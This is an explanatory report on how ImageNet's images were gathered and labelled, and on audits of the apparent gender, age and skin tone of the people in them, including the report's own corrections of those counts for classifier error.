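# Demographic Representation in ImageNet: How the Dataset Was Built and What Audits Have Found

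## How ImageNet was gathered, labelled and checked

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, each labelled with an English noun. A team at Princeton University, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, began building it in 2007 to train and test programs that recognise what a picture shows, and published the first part in 2009. It was far larger than any other collection open to researchers with labels checked by hand. TinyImages, from 2008, had 80 million pictures, but they measured only 32 by 32 pixels and nobody had verified their labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) compares the 3 million images in ImageNet's first release with the 37,000 in LabelMe, 30,000 in PASCAL VOC and 9,000 in CalTech101, which researchers commonly used before it. By November 2024, other works had cited the paper that introduced ImageNet more than 76,000 times.

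ImageNet takes its nouns from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling by hand in 1985. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into a synset, so "car" and "automobile" share one. Each synset has a short definition, called a gloss, and a place in a tree of "is a" relations, in which a greyhound is a dog and a dog is a mammal. An ImageNet category is a synset with photographs attached. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) count 14,197,122 images in the 21,841 synsets of full ImageNet, or about 650 per synset.

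Researchers who write "ImageNet" usually mean the challenge set, a smaller selection of 1,000 categories for the yearly image recognition competition that the team started in 2010. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024), a history of the dataset's versions, reports that this selection, settled in 2012, has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. It also reports that a neural network called AlexNet reached an error rate of 16% that year, compared with around 25% for the leading programs of 2011. AlexNet's win started the boom in deep learning. Practitioners now often train a model on the 1,000 categories first and then adapt it to a quite different task (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*), so the photographs influence systems that have nothing to do with the categories.

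### People in a dataset of objects

Full ImageNet has a branch of categories for kinds of people, such as "programmer". In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) count 2,832 categories in this person subtree, which hold roughly 8.3% of all the images, or nearly 1.2 million. The challenge set has three person categories: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

The challenge set contains many people. To produce a 2022 version with blurred faces, its makers ran a commercial face detector, Amazon Rekognition, over the images and had human annotators check whatever it flagged. Luccioni and Crawford report that this process found 562,626 faces in 1,431,093 images, with at least one face in 17% of the images.

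The 17 per cent of images that show a face amount to about 243,000. The three person categories contain at most 4,350 images in total, because no category has more than 1,300 training, 50 validation and 100 test images. So at least 98 per cent of the images that show a face are in categories that name something other than a person. Counting faces also misses people who have their backs to the camera.

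These are incidental people, such as the owner holding a dog's lead or the musician playing a cello. Yang and colleagues mention pets, household objects and sports as categories where they appear. The ImageNet team told its workers to accept any picture that showed the object, whatever else was in the frame, so a bystander was not a reason to reject a picture.

### What an audit can record

ImageNet has no labels for gender, age or skin tone. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the datasets that fairness researchers use, lists no sensitive features for ImageNet beyond what the names of the person categories may reveal. Auditors therefore have to judge these attributes from the photographs themselves or have a trained model (an annotator model) do it. Either way, the result is a perceived attribute, such as how old someone looks or what gender a viewer takes them for, which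 may differ from what the person would say. Yang and colleagues give this caveat about their own annotations, since the gender expression an annotator sees may not match the person's gender identity.

An audit that records skin tone has not measured race, although readers often assume it has. Skin tone is how skin looks under a particular light, while race depends on ancestry, the country, and how people classify themselves and one another.

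Auditors also need a baseline to measure a representation gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor looks at 100 pictures from the category "programmer" and judges that 20 of them show women. That share is 30 percentage points below the share of women in a population that is half women, and 5 points below their share in a workforce where they hold a quarter of the programming jobs. In a country where women hold 15% of those jobs, it is 5 points above. Someone who calls women "underrepresented" in this category has to say which baseline they are using, and the right one depends on what the pictures are for.

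It is harder to choose a benchmark for representation when people appear in photographs incidentally. One could compare the share of women among people in photographs of trombones with their share of the population, of trombonists, or of people who put such photographs on the web, but it is hard to see where the last two figures would come from. Most of the people in the challenge set appear incidentally.

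### From a noun to ten thousand pictures

In *ImageNet*, the dataset's founding paper, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 clean images each, and hoped to reach about 50 million images within two years. The 2009 release covered twelve branches of WordNet: mammal, bird, fish, reptile, amphibian, vehicle, furniture, musical instrument, geological formation, tool, flower and fruit. It contained 5,247 synsets and 3.2 million images, about half of them mammals and birds.

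The person subtree was not among the twelve, and the team added it later as they worked through the rest of the tree. WordNet also lists humans as a species of mammal, however, and "human" was among the 22 categories that Deng and colleagues used in one experiment. The team included kinds of people for much the same reason as kinds of furniture, because WordNet had nouns for them and the team planned to cover its nouns.

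The team made one exception, according to Yang and colleagues, by removing every synset whose gloss contained the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This filter depended entirely on the wording of WordNet's glosses, and it missed a number of offensive categories.

For each remaining synset, the team sent the synonyms to several image search engines. *Construction and Analysis of a Large Scale Image Ontology*, a poster by the ImageNet team, lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, and only about one result in ten showed the right thing. To get 500 to 1,000 good pictures, the team needed about ten thousand candidates, so it had to run more queries.

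The team expanded its search queries in two ways. One was to add a word from a parent synset if that word also appeared in the gloss, which is WordNet's definition of the synset. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England", so the team searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". It did not search for "whippet mammal", because "mammal" is not in the gloss. This condition keeps the added words close to those a person might use to caption such a picture.

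The team also translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using existing WordNets in those languages. After removing duplicates, the team had an average of over 10,000 candidate images per synset.

Yang and colleagues list these steps (more keywords, more languages, several search engines) as ImageNet's measures to diversify its images. The extra keywords describe the object, so they do not specifically diversify the people shown with it. Searching for "whippet dog", for example, finds more whippets but not specifically a wider range of people holding them. Translating the keywords is more promising, since Chinese or Spanish web pages presumably show a different set of people, but Deng and colleagues do not report how many of the images they kept came from each language.

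The search engines mattered more than either. They could not then analyse the content of a picture, so they relied mostly on captions and tags. Who appeared in ImageNet therefore depended first on who had put captioned photographs on the web, and then on how the engines ranked them. Researchers have since found gender bias in such rankings.

### How the votes worked

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) stresses that the query determined a candidate picture's label before anyone looked at the picture. Workers only confirmed or rejected a noun that somebody else had proposed, rather than naming what they saw.

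Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, checked the candidate pictures. Each worker saw a set of pictures with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and was asked to select every picture that contained an example of the category. Because people make mistakes, some ignore the instructions, and even honest workers disagree about hard cases, the ImageNet team had several workers vote on each picture independently.

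How many votes are enough? Deng and colleagues noticed that the answer varies by category. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, whereas a Burmese cat takes some knowledge. Their procedure adapts to this, one synset at a time:

1. Take a random sample of the candidate pictures and have at least ten workers vote on each.
2. From those votes, draw up a table that gives, for any combination of yes and no votes, the probability that the picture is a good one.
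3. For every remaining picture, keep collecting votes until the probability in the table passes a preset threshold.

The published table for the two cats, with its rows put in a different order, looks like this.

| Yes votes | No votes | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
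| 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

If the threshold were 0.95 (an invented figure, since the paper gives none), two yes votes would be enough to accept a picture of a cat, because they give a confidence of 0.97. For a Burmese cat, two yes votes give only 0.83, so about 17 of every hundred pictures with those votes would show some other animal. A third yes raises the confidence to 0.90, which is still too low, and the picture goes to a fourth worker. A yes and a no nearly cancel out, so two yes votes and one no give about the same confidence as a single yes, 0.85 for the cat and 0.68 or 0.69 for the Burmese cat.

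The scheme works for cats, but the confidence table is based only on the votes of ten or more workers on the sample. A "good" picture is therefore, in effect, one that a larger crowd would accept, and the table cannot be used to detect errors that come from an assumption the crowd shares.

This voting process could affect which pictures of people were accepted. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people more readily said yes to pictures that fitted a stereotype. In the category "nurse", for example, a few workers might hesitate over a picture of a man in a nurse's uniform, and one might vote no. On the Burmese cat figures, one no after two yes votes lowers the confidence from 0.83 to 0.68, so his picture would need several more yes votes to be included, while pictures of women would be accepted without them. The category would then contain fewer men than the search engines had supplied,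 even if every worker answered in good faith. Whether this happened in ImageNet, and how often, is unknown, because finding out would require the rejected candidates and their votes.

The ImageNet poster measures disagreement among workers by the entropy of their votes on each picture, d = −(f log f + (1 − f) log(1 − f)), where f is the fraction of workers who said yes and the logarithm is to base 2. A picture scores 0 if all ten workers reject it, 0.72 if eight of the ten say yes, and 0.88 if three do. Averaged over a synset, the score measures how hard that category is to recognise. The team calculated this average for mammals, birds and musical instruments to see how difficulty changes further down the WordNet tree. The same calculation on the person subtree would have shown early on which kinds of people the workers disagreed about.

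### Who the workers were

The first labellers were Princeton students. In passages from her memoir *The Worlds I See* (2023), excerpted online by the reader Juneleung Chan, Li recalls an email offering undergraduates $10 an hour to download and label images. The work went far too slowly, and at one point Google blocked the team's downloads. The team solved the labour problem by using Mechanical Turk.

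Hardt and Recht estimate that about 49,000 workers from 167 countries filtered ImageNet's candidate images over several years. Yang and colleagues report more than 50,000 workers and more than 160 million candidate images. If 14.2 million of those images were kept, the workers accepted roughly 9%, which is close to the estimate that one search result in ten was suitable.

ImageNet's workers came from 167 countries, but this figure does not show that they were a cross-section of the world. It would be the same if 48,834 of them lived in one country and one lived in each of the other 166. Assessing how representative they were would require the number of workers, or better, the number of votes, per country, along with the workers' gender, age and first language. None of the accounts of ImageNet's construction gives this information. Where the literature does discuss the workers' suitability,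 the concern is their skill. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) notes that fine-grained categories require an extra step to train or test workers before they label anything.

*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), a critical history of ImageNet, finds that texts about the dataset tend to obscure some of the labour behind it. This matters because the workers' shared assumptions may have influenced which pictures of people were included, and it is now probably impossible to find out who those workers were. The ImageNet team gave more detail later, when it brought in twelve graduate students to review the person categories. It reported how many countries the students came from and that they included men and women and a handful of racial groups.

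### How the challenge got its 1,000 categories

For the first competition, in 2010, the organisers drew synsets at random from those then in ImageNet and removed by hand the ones they found too obscure. Russakovsky and colleagues add that no category could sit above another in the tree, so the list could not include both "dog" and "whippet".

The list then changed twice, for technical reasons. In 2011 the competition added a task that required programs to mark where the object was in the picture. This made a category like "New Zealand beach" awkward, because a beach has no clear outline, and 321 categories changed. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 more with breeds of dog, to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart. The list has not changed since, and 639 of its categories have been there from the beginning. Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 breeds of dog in the final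 list, while Hardt and Recht count 118. Hardt and Recht also remark that the reasons for the exact choice of 1,000 categories are "not entirely clear".

Person categories make up 13% of the synsets in full ImageNet, so a random draw of 1,000 synsets would have included about 130 of them, but the challenge set has only three. The comparison is rough, because ImageNet was still growing in 2010 and may have had few person categories to draw from. The organisers may also have removed them by hand, or the changes of 2011 may have removed some. Russakovsky and colleagues do not discuss why there are so few. Because it has so few, the challenge set avoided nearly all of the problems that the person subtree later caused.

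The dataset still contained people, and the choice of object categories indirectly affected which people appeared, though nobody selected them on purpose. The 90 dog breeds, included to test software on similar-looking dogs, had between 732 and 1,300 training images each. They added roughly 66,000 to 117,000 photographs, which included an unknown number of dog owners, handlers and judges. The pictures they replaced were dropped, along with any people in them.

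### What the makers checked

The main check measured the precision of the labels, meaning the proportion of pictures in a category that show what the label names. Deng and colleagues sampled 80 synsets at each depth of the mammal and vehicle subtrees, had a separate group of people verify every picture, and found an average precision of 99.7%. The ImageNet poster gives a more cautious figure of over 97%. For the competition, Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, also a precision of 99.7%.

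Neither exercise provides much evidence about pictures labelled as a kind of person. Mammals and vehicles can usually be identified from the picture, unlike a philanthropist. The 1,500 test images came from a set of 100,000, with 100 per category, so an even draw would have included only four or five from the three person categories.

Later relabelling also suggests that the 99.7% figure is too high for the labels in general. According to Luccioni and Crawford, Beyer and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation images in 2020 with a more careful procedure that allowed several labels per image. About 3,500 images (7%) ended up with no label. The two results are not quite comparable, because the 2009 workers answered a yes-or-no question about one proposed noun, which made it easier to say yes.

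The more basic problem for this report is that precision can be perfect whatever mix of people the pictures show. If all 1,300 training pictures of baseball players showed young white men, every label would still be correct.

Deng and colleagues also measured diversity, by which they meant variation in objects' appearance, position, viewpoint and pose, as well as in backgrounds and in how much other things hid the objects, rather than demographic diversity. They averaged all the images in a category pixel by pixel and saved the result as a losslessly compressed file. The more the images differ, the closer their average is to a grey blur, which compresses well, so a smaller file indicates a more diverse category. Using averages shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, they compared elephants, okapis, pandas and platypuses in ImageNet with the same animals in Caltech101, an older dataset, and found that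 ImageNet's files were smaller.

An invented example shows why this cannot reveal a demographic skew. Each photograph is a strip of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 100 for white. One person occupies one pixel against a white background. That pixel has a brightness of 60 if the person has light skin and 20 if they have dark skin. Each category has eight photographs. In the first three rows below, a person appears at each position in two of the eight photographs. In the third row, which is the mixed category, one of the two people at each position has light skin and the other has dark skin.

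| The eight people | Average strip |
|---|---|
| All light-skinned, in varied positions | 90, 90, 90, 90 |
| All dark-skinned, in varied positions | 80, 80, 80, 80 |
| Four of each, in varied positions | 85, 85, 85, 85 |
| Four of each, all in the second position | 100, 40, 100, 100 |

The 90 in the top row is the average value of any one pixel, where two pictures show a person and six show background, or (2 × 60 + 6 × 100) / 8. The first three strips are each a single shade of grey and compress to practically the same file size, so a category with only light-skinned people, one with only dark-skinned people and one with an even mix all get the same top score for diversity. The fourth strip has a dark spot, which makes its file larger, so it counts as the least diverse of the four, although its people are as mixed as those in the third and differ only in where they stand.

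The measure captures gender and age even less well than skin tone. In the toy example they have no effect on the pixels, and in real photographs they show mostly in details that averaging and shrinking remove. The measure did work for its makers' purpose, which was to show that the elephants in ImageNet's photographs vary in position and in the direction they face.

The competition's organisers, Russakovsky and colleagues, extended the analysis by describing the 1,000 categories along eight dimensions. These also concern objects, and include how much of the picture the object fills, how many of the object there are and how cluttered the scene is.

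### Whether anyone considered gender, age, skin tone or race

Neither the 2009 paper nor the 2014 paper describes any check on the gender, age, skin tone or race of the people in the pictures. The only filter related to people checked the wording of each gloss, before any pictures were collected.

Quality control involved pictures of people in two cases, and in both somebody looked closely at the pictures to establish where in the frame the people were. Deng and colleagues included "human" among the 22 categories on which they tried out a method for locating objects. Later, when the competition needed workers to draw a box around each object, Russakovsky and colleagues tested the box-drawing system on 200 pictures from each of ten categories, including "people", balloons, bears and bookshelves. Across the ten categories, 97.9% of the pictures had a box around every object that should have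 one, and 99.2% of the boxes were tight.

Deng and colleagues also complain of a strong bias in existing datasets, meaning too many pictures of common objects and too few of rare ones. Russakovsky and colleagues cite a well-known paper by Torralba and Efros on the bias inherent in any standard dataset. That paper is about how the pictures are taken. So the makers knew that a dataset could be lopsided but, in print at least, applied the idea to things rather than people.

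All of this concerns what the team wrote down, and they may have had discussions or taken precautions that they did not record. For example, they applied the gloss filter while building ImageNet, but Deng and colleagues do not mention it in the founding paper. Yang and colleagues described it ten years later.

The makers' later statements suggest the opposite, though not conclusively. Li told Levy (2023), in *Fei-Fei Li Started an AI Revolution by Seeing Like an Algorithm*, that in the pioneering days "we didn't know nearly as much as we know today". Levy adds that by "we" she meant people in general as well as her own small team. In her memoir, *The Worlds I See*, Li writes of a "twinge of culpability" at the news that Google's software had labelled Black people as gorillas, and she blames an internet that gives a "predominantly white, Western, and often male picture of everyday life". Raymond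 Pun's review of the memoir in College & Research Libraries quotes a passage on the lack of diversity in datasets, where she adds "ImageNet included".

These are general admissions from many years later, and they make it likely that the question had little or no place in the work at the time. However, there seems to be no statement about whether anyone on the team ever raised it.

The ImageNet team appears not to have counted the people in its pictures by demographic group in the years around 2009. Li, Deng and Russakovsky, who had built ImageNet and run the competition, co-wrote *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang et al., 2019), for which workers annotated the gender, skin colour and age of people in the pictures from scratch. The paper reviews earlier work on the demographics of the challenge set but mentions no earlier count by the team, though it was the obvious place to do so. The only count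 of gender and age it cites is by two other researchers, Dulhanty and Wong, published in 2019, ten years after the first pictures went online.

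## The first automated count of apparent gender and age, 2019

*Auditing ImageNet* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2019), a workshop paper from the University of Waterloo, counted the faces in the challenge set's training images and in the person subtree by apparent age and gender. Dulhanty and Wong used models to label the faces because paying people to label nearly 2.5 million pictures would have cost too much. *Issues in Computer Vision Data Collection* (Dulhanty, 2020), a master's thesis, describes the same audit more fully and compares its figures with the US population.

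### From a photograph to a label

The method has three steps:

1. A face detector, FaceBoxes, searches each image and gives every face it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1. Only faces that score 0.9 or more go on to the next step.
2. An age model estimates how old the person looks, in years.
3. A gender model gives the face a number between 0 and 1. The researchers split this scale at 0.5 and counted the faces on one side as female and those on the other as male.

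The age and gender models both come from DEX (Deep EXpectation), a project whose age model won a 2015 competition for estimating how old people look. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool report in *IMDB-WIKI* that the training data consisted of 523,051 photographs of celebrities, most of them actors on the film website IMDb and the rest from Wikipedia. They calculated each person's age from the date of birth and the date of the photograph, and took the gender from the same profile. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet, as was usual at the time. The models that labelled ImageNet's faces had therefore already been trained on ImageNet, which Dulhanty and Wong do not discuss.

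The age network has 101 outputs, one for the probability of each age from 0 to 100. The estimate is the average of these ages, weighted by probability. If the network gave a face a 50% chance of being 50 and a 50% chance of being 80, the estimate would be 65. Averaging probably pulls uncertain estimates towards middle age, which would affect the count of older people.

The cut-off of 0.9 is strict. Dulhanty reports at least one person in 8.23% of the challenge set's training images, or about 105,000, but work on the blurred version later found a face in 17%. The audit therefore seems to have missed about half of the images that show a face, presumably those where the face is small, blurred or turned away. As Dulhanty points out, it also missed everyone whose face is out of the frame.

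Dulhanty and Wong checked whether their face detector, FaceBoxes, missed some groups more than others by testing it on 1,000 images labelled by hand for age and gender. Its average precision was above 99% for every group except boys under 15, for whom it was 93.75%. They did not test it by skin tone. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested commercial detectors by skin tone on deliberately degraded pictures, and found an error rate of 9.7% for people with darker skin and 8.5% for people with lighter skin. This is a reason to suspect a similar gap in FaceBoxes, but not evidence of one, because FaceBoxes is a different product.

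### What the count found

The gender model labelled 41.62% of the faces in the challenge set as female, though a later count produced a different figure. In the person subtree, the share was 31.11%. The table compares each group's percentage of all the faces with its percentage of the US population in 2009, the baseline in Dulhanty's thesis. Dulhanty chose the United States because it was the largest single source of ImageNet's pictures.

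| Apparent age | Challenge set, men | Challenge set, women | Person subtree, men | Person subtree, women | US, men | US, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 4.06 | 3.01 | 3.35 | 1.66 | 10.41 | 9.94 |
| 15–29 | 27.11 | 23.72 | 24.63 | 16.95 | 10.64 | 10.30 |
| 30–44 | 17.81 | 9.02 | 21.02 | 7.36 | 9.97 | 10.12 |
| 45–59 | 8.48 | 5.08 | 16.87 | 3.70 | 10.23 | 10.70 |
| 60 and over | 0.91 | 0.80 | 3.02 | 1.44 | 7.87 | 9.82 |
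| All | 58.38 | 41.62 | 68.89 | 31.11 | 49.12 | 50.88 |

(The thesis prints 0.30 for American women aged 15 to 29, but the totals in its table require 10.30.)

These are shares of faces rather than of photographs, so a team picture with eleven men in it counts eleven times.

Men aged 15 to 29 are the largest group in the challenge set, at 27.11%, but women of that age also appear at more than twice their share of the American population. The shortage of women begins in the 30 to 44 age group, where the models counted almost two men for every woman. This group accounts for more than half of the overall gap between men and women.

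People over 60 make up only 1.71% of the faces in the challenge set, compared with 17.69% of Americans. In a test, the age model's estimates for people over 60 were off by 8.4 years on average, enough to place a 65-year-old in the 45 to 59 group. But even if everyone the model placed in that group was really over 60, the share would be only 15.3%, so older people are scarce in the challenge set almost regardless of the model's errors. The same assumption gives 25% for the person subtree, so the shortage there is less certain.

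### Fish, firearms and dogs

Dulhanty and Wong also ranked the categories by how uneven they were, leaving out any that had fewer than 20 images or had faces detected in less than 15% of their images. The following are some of the most skewed categories in the challenge set.

| Category | Labelled male (%) | Category | Labelled female (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracouta (a fish) | 94.24 | Brassiere | 88.59 |
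| Baseball player | 93.47 | Golden retriever | 88.29 |
| Gar (a fish) | 92.76 | Bikini | 85.91 |
| Tench (a fish) | 92.40 | Miniskirt | 85.14 |
| Bulletproof vest | 89.33 | Cocker spaniel | 83.82 |
| Assault rifle | 88.12 | Lipstick | 82.81 |

Dulhanty found a face in 60% of the tench pictures and 66% of the barracouta pictures, higher shares than in the categories for seat belts or feather boas. The ImageNet team collected pictures by searching the web, and many of the results for these fish presumably showed anglers holding their catch.

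Some of these skews are hard to object to, such as those for clothing made for one gender, which Dulhanty sets aside. In the thesis, Dulhanty is more concerned about lab coats, where the model labelled 38.46% of the faces female, and about academic gowns and judges' robes, where it labelled 40.82% female. The figure for suits was 14.79%.

The figures cover every detected face, whether or not the category applies to that person. In the category "bridegroom", 42.09% of the faces were labelled female. Some of those faces may have been mislabelled, but wedding photographs usually include the bride.

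The rankings for the person subtree are much less reliable, because a category with 20 images could enter the ranking with faces in only three of them. Several categories came out as 100% male, including "spree killer", "agnostic" and "hacker", and "bombshell" and "dyspeptic" came out as 100% female. Another all-male category, "Kennan", refers to one man, the American diplomat George F. Kennan. The category names are more informative than the percentages. Dulhanty notes that the categories with the most women include many sexual terms, such as "nymphet" and "wanton", and that the categories with the most men include no comparable terms.

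### Testing the gender model

These results depend on the accuracy of the gender model, which Dulhanty and Wong tested on two sets of faces with known labels. On APPA-REAL, a collection made for research on apparent age, the model labelled 91.00% of faces correctly, including 94.15% of men's faces and 88.04% of women's. It did worst on children under 15, at 77.62%.

The other test used faces from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested whether commercial gender classifiers worked equally well on everyone. Buolamwini and Gebru found that the existing test sets consisted mostly of people with light skin, so they built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries that had many women in parliament and that together covered both ends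 of the range of skin tones.

A dermatologist sorted the portraits by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the lightest skin) to type VI (the darkest). Dermatologists use the scale to judge the risk of skin cancer. It is coarse for sorting portraits, because three of the six types can apply to people whom others see as white, leaving few for everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly because a judgement from a photograph can easily be off by one type.

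They then tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.7% for IBM and 34.5% for Face++. For lighter-skinned men, none was above 0.8%.

The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin tones. Microsoft's service made errors there only on darker-skinned women, mislabelling 23.8% of them.

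DEX has the same weakness. On these portraits it labelled every man correctly but only 83.57% of the women, and its accuracy for women falls steeply as skin gets darker.

| Fitzpatrick type | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women labelled correctly (%) | 98.31 | 97.14 | 95.08 | 86.11 | 68.79 | 62.77 |

The average for darker-skinned women is 69%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Dulhanty and Wong state that the model would bias their count, but they went ahead to produce a first figure that others could improve on.

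Skin tone itself may not cause the errors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) changed the skin tone in photographs while keeping everything else the same, and the gender labels hardly changed. It concluded that the errors probably come from other features that correlate with skin tone. Buolamwini and Gebru had suggested that the cause might be facial geometry, or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

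### The skin-tone gap since 2018

By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Microsoft later announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would stop offering gender and age estimates to new customers in June 2022 and to existing customers a year later.

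The original test is now hard to repeat. The Algorithmic Justice League no longer provides the portraits because European data protection law covers many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

Newer general-purpose models do much better on average. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that handle text, images and sound. On images from Casual Conversations, a collection of videos of about 3,000 people, the models correctly labelled 93.3% to 99.2% of women and 97.5% to 99.2% of men. These figures combine darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women, so they cannot show whether the gap Buolamwini and Gebru found has closed.

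The direction of the error also varies. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that two families of models had opposite gender biases on closely cropped faces.

The open-source classifiers that researchers download for counts like this one can still fail badly. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) describes a test of three of them on computer-generated faces. One of them, DeepFace, correctly classified at least 98.5% of the men, but only 11.3% of the women whom an older image model had generated to look unhappy. The image generator may have caused some of these errors.

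Researchers still use DeepFace. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used it to label 8,100 generated pictures of people at work, and it labelled 76.4% of them male. One author checked 50 of the labels by eye and agreed with 48. This check is small but useful, because if half the pictures had shown women, DeepFace must have mislabelled more than half of those women, and we would expect about 13 errors in the 50 labels rather than two.

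All these tools also lack a label for non-binary people, which better accuracy will not fix. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites earlier tests in which commercial services did consistently worse on transgender people and could not label non-binary people at all. DEX also has only two gender labels, so Dulhanty and Wong's count places every non-binary person in one of them.

### Correcting the count for the model's errors

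Anyone who knows a model's error rates can work backwards from its count to the real share of women. The correction below is this reference's own calculation and does not appear in the paper or the thesis.

The faces that a model labels female are the women it got right plus the men it got wrong. Rearranging this gives:

true share = (measured share − men mislabelled female) / (women labelled correctly − men mislabelled female)

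On APPA-REAL, the model labelled 88.04% of women correctly and mislabelled 5.85% of men as women. For the challenge set, the formula gives a share of women of (0.4162 − 0.0585) / (0.8804 − 0.0585), or about 43.5%. In a set of 1,000 faces with 435 women and 565 men, the model would label about 383 women and 33 men as female, a total of 416, which matches the measured share of 41.62%.

The model mislabelled no men in the Pilot Parliaments portraits, so the formula reduces to 0.4162 / 0.8357. This gives a corrected share of women in the challenge set of about 49.8%, nearly equal to that of men.

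| Source of the error rates | Women in the challenge set (%) | Women in the person subtree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.6 | 31.1 |
| APPA-REAL | 43.5 | 30.7 |
| APPA-REAL, each age group separately | 44.3 | 32.2 |
| Pilot Parliaments | 49.8 | 37.2 |

One of these corrections lowers the share of women, even though the model misses women more often than men, because men greatly outnumber women in the person subtree. With the APPA-REAL rates, the few per cent of men whom the model labels female slightly outnumber the women it misses. However, many of the errors on men in that test involved boys and men over 60, and ImageNet has few of either. Correcting each age group with its own error rates therefore gives a somewhat higher share of women.

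Labelling errors are much less likely to explain the gap between men and women in the person subtree than the one in the challenge set. For women to make up half of the people in the challenge set, the model would have had to label about 83% of the women correctly and mislabel no men, which is almost exactly what it did on the Pilot Parliaments portraits. For women to make up half of the person subtree, its accuracy on women would have had to be as low as 62%, again with no men mislabelled. Its accuracy was that low only for women with the darkest skin type. Unless nearly all the women in the person subtree were as hard to label, they are a minority there.

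The 49.8% figure for the challenge set is probably too high. Nearly half of the women in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark have darker skin, because Buolamwini and Gebru chose the countries with skin tone in mind. In Adience, an older set of face photographs whose skin tones they also labelled, about 14% of the women have darker skin. If the proportion in ImageNet were similar, the model's results on the portraits suggest it would have labelled about 93% of ImageNet's women correctly. The corrected share of women would then be about 45% for the challenge set and 33% or 34% for the person subtree.

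Even this corrected estimate uses error rates measured on official portraits, in which an adult faces the camera in good light. People in ImageNet photographs may be holding up a fish or looking at a dog. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on less controlled photographs. Errors on men would rise too, which would lower the corrected share of women again. APPA-REAL differs from ImageNet in its mix of ages and kind of pictures, so its error rates may not hold for ImageNet either.

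A model's error rates can differ greatly even between datasets that look alike. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal, which Elobaid tested, labelled gender correctly for 95.4% of images from the first version of Casual Conversations and 48.8% from the second. The only good way to learn DEX's error rates on ImageNet would be to compare its labels with people's labels for a random sample of ImageNet's faces. Dulhanty and Wong did not do this. They planned to improve the gender model with labels from a different dataset.

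They did not count skin tone or race, although they mention Stock and Cisse's evidence that a model trained on ImageNet associated basketball with Black people. They planned to add Fitzpatrick skin types and facial measurements later, but the following year's thesis still covers only age and gender. This also leaves the gender count unsettled. Whether women make up 45% of the people in the challenge set or nearly half depends partly on how many of them have darker skin, which the audit did not measure.

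## Two recounts of the people in the challenge images, 2020 and 2021

The 2019 count by Dulhanty and Wong relied on DEX, a gender model that often labelled darker-skinned women as men. A year later, Vinay Prabhu of UnifyID AI Labs in California and Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student at University College Dublin, ran a second model over the challenge set and found an even smaller share of women. They wanted to know how many people appeared in the photographs without having agreed to it. Their model was InsightFace, an open-source toolkit that finds faces and estimates age and gender, and in *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) compared its output with the published DEX labels.

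| Training images | DEX, 2019 | InsightFace, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces counted | 132,201 | 97,678 |
| Labelled women | about 55,000 (41.6%) | 26,195 (26.8%) |
| Labelled men | about 77,200 (58.4%) | 71,439 (73.2%) |

InsightFace counted about 5,700 fewer men and 28,800 fewer women than DEX. Its face detector may have missed many women, or its gender model may have labelled many women as men. The published totals are not enough to tell which. For the detector alone to explain the gap, it would have had to miss more than half of the women in the DEX count but only 7% of the men, which seems unlikely. If it missed men and women at the same rate, DEX would have labelled as female about 40,600 of the faces InsightFace detected, compared with the 26,195 that InsightFace labelled female. The two models would then disagree about the gender of at least 15% of the faces.

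DEX's count is probably closer to the truth. If women made up 26.8% of the faces, DEX must have labelled at least 20% of the men as women, but it did so for fewer than 6% of the men in test images with known labels. The corrections in the previous section put the share of women at roughly 45%. If that is right, InsightFace correctly labelled at most 60% of the women whose faces it detected. These comparisons assume that both models detected a similar mix of faces. Prabhu and Birhane report no error rates for InsightFace, so its count cannot be corrected directly.

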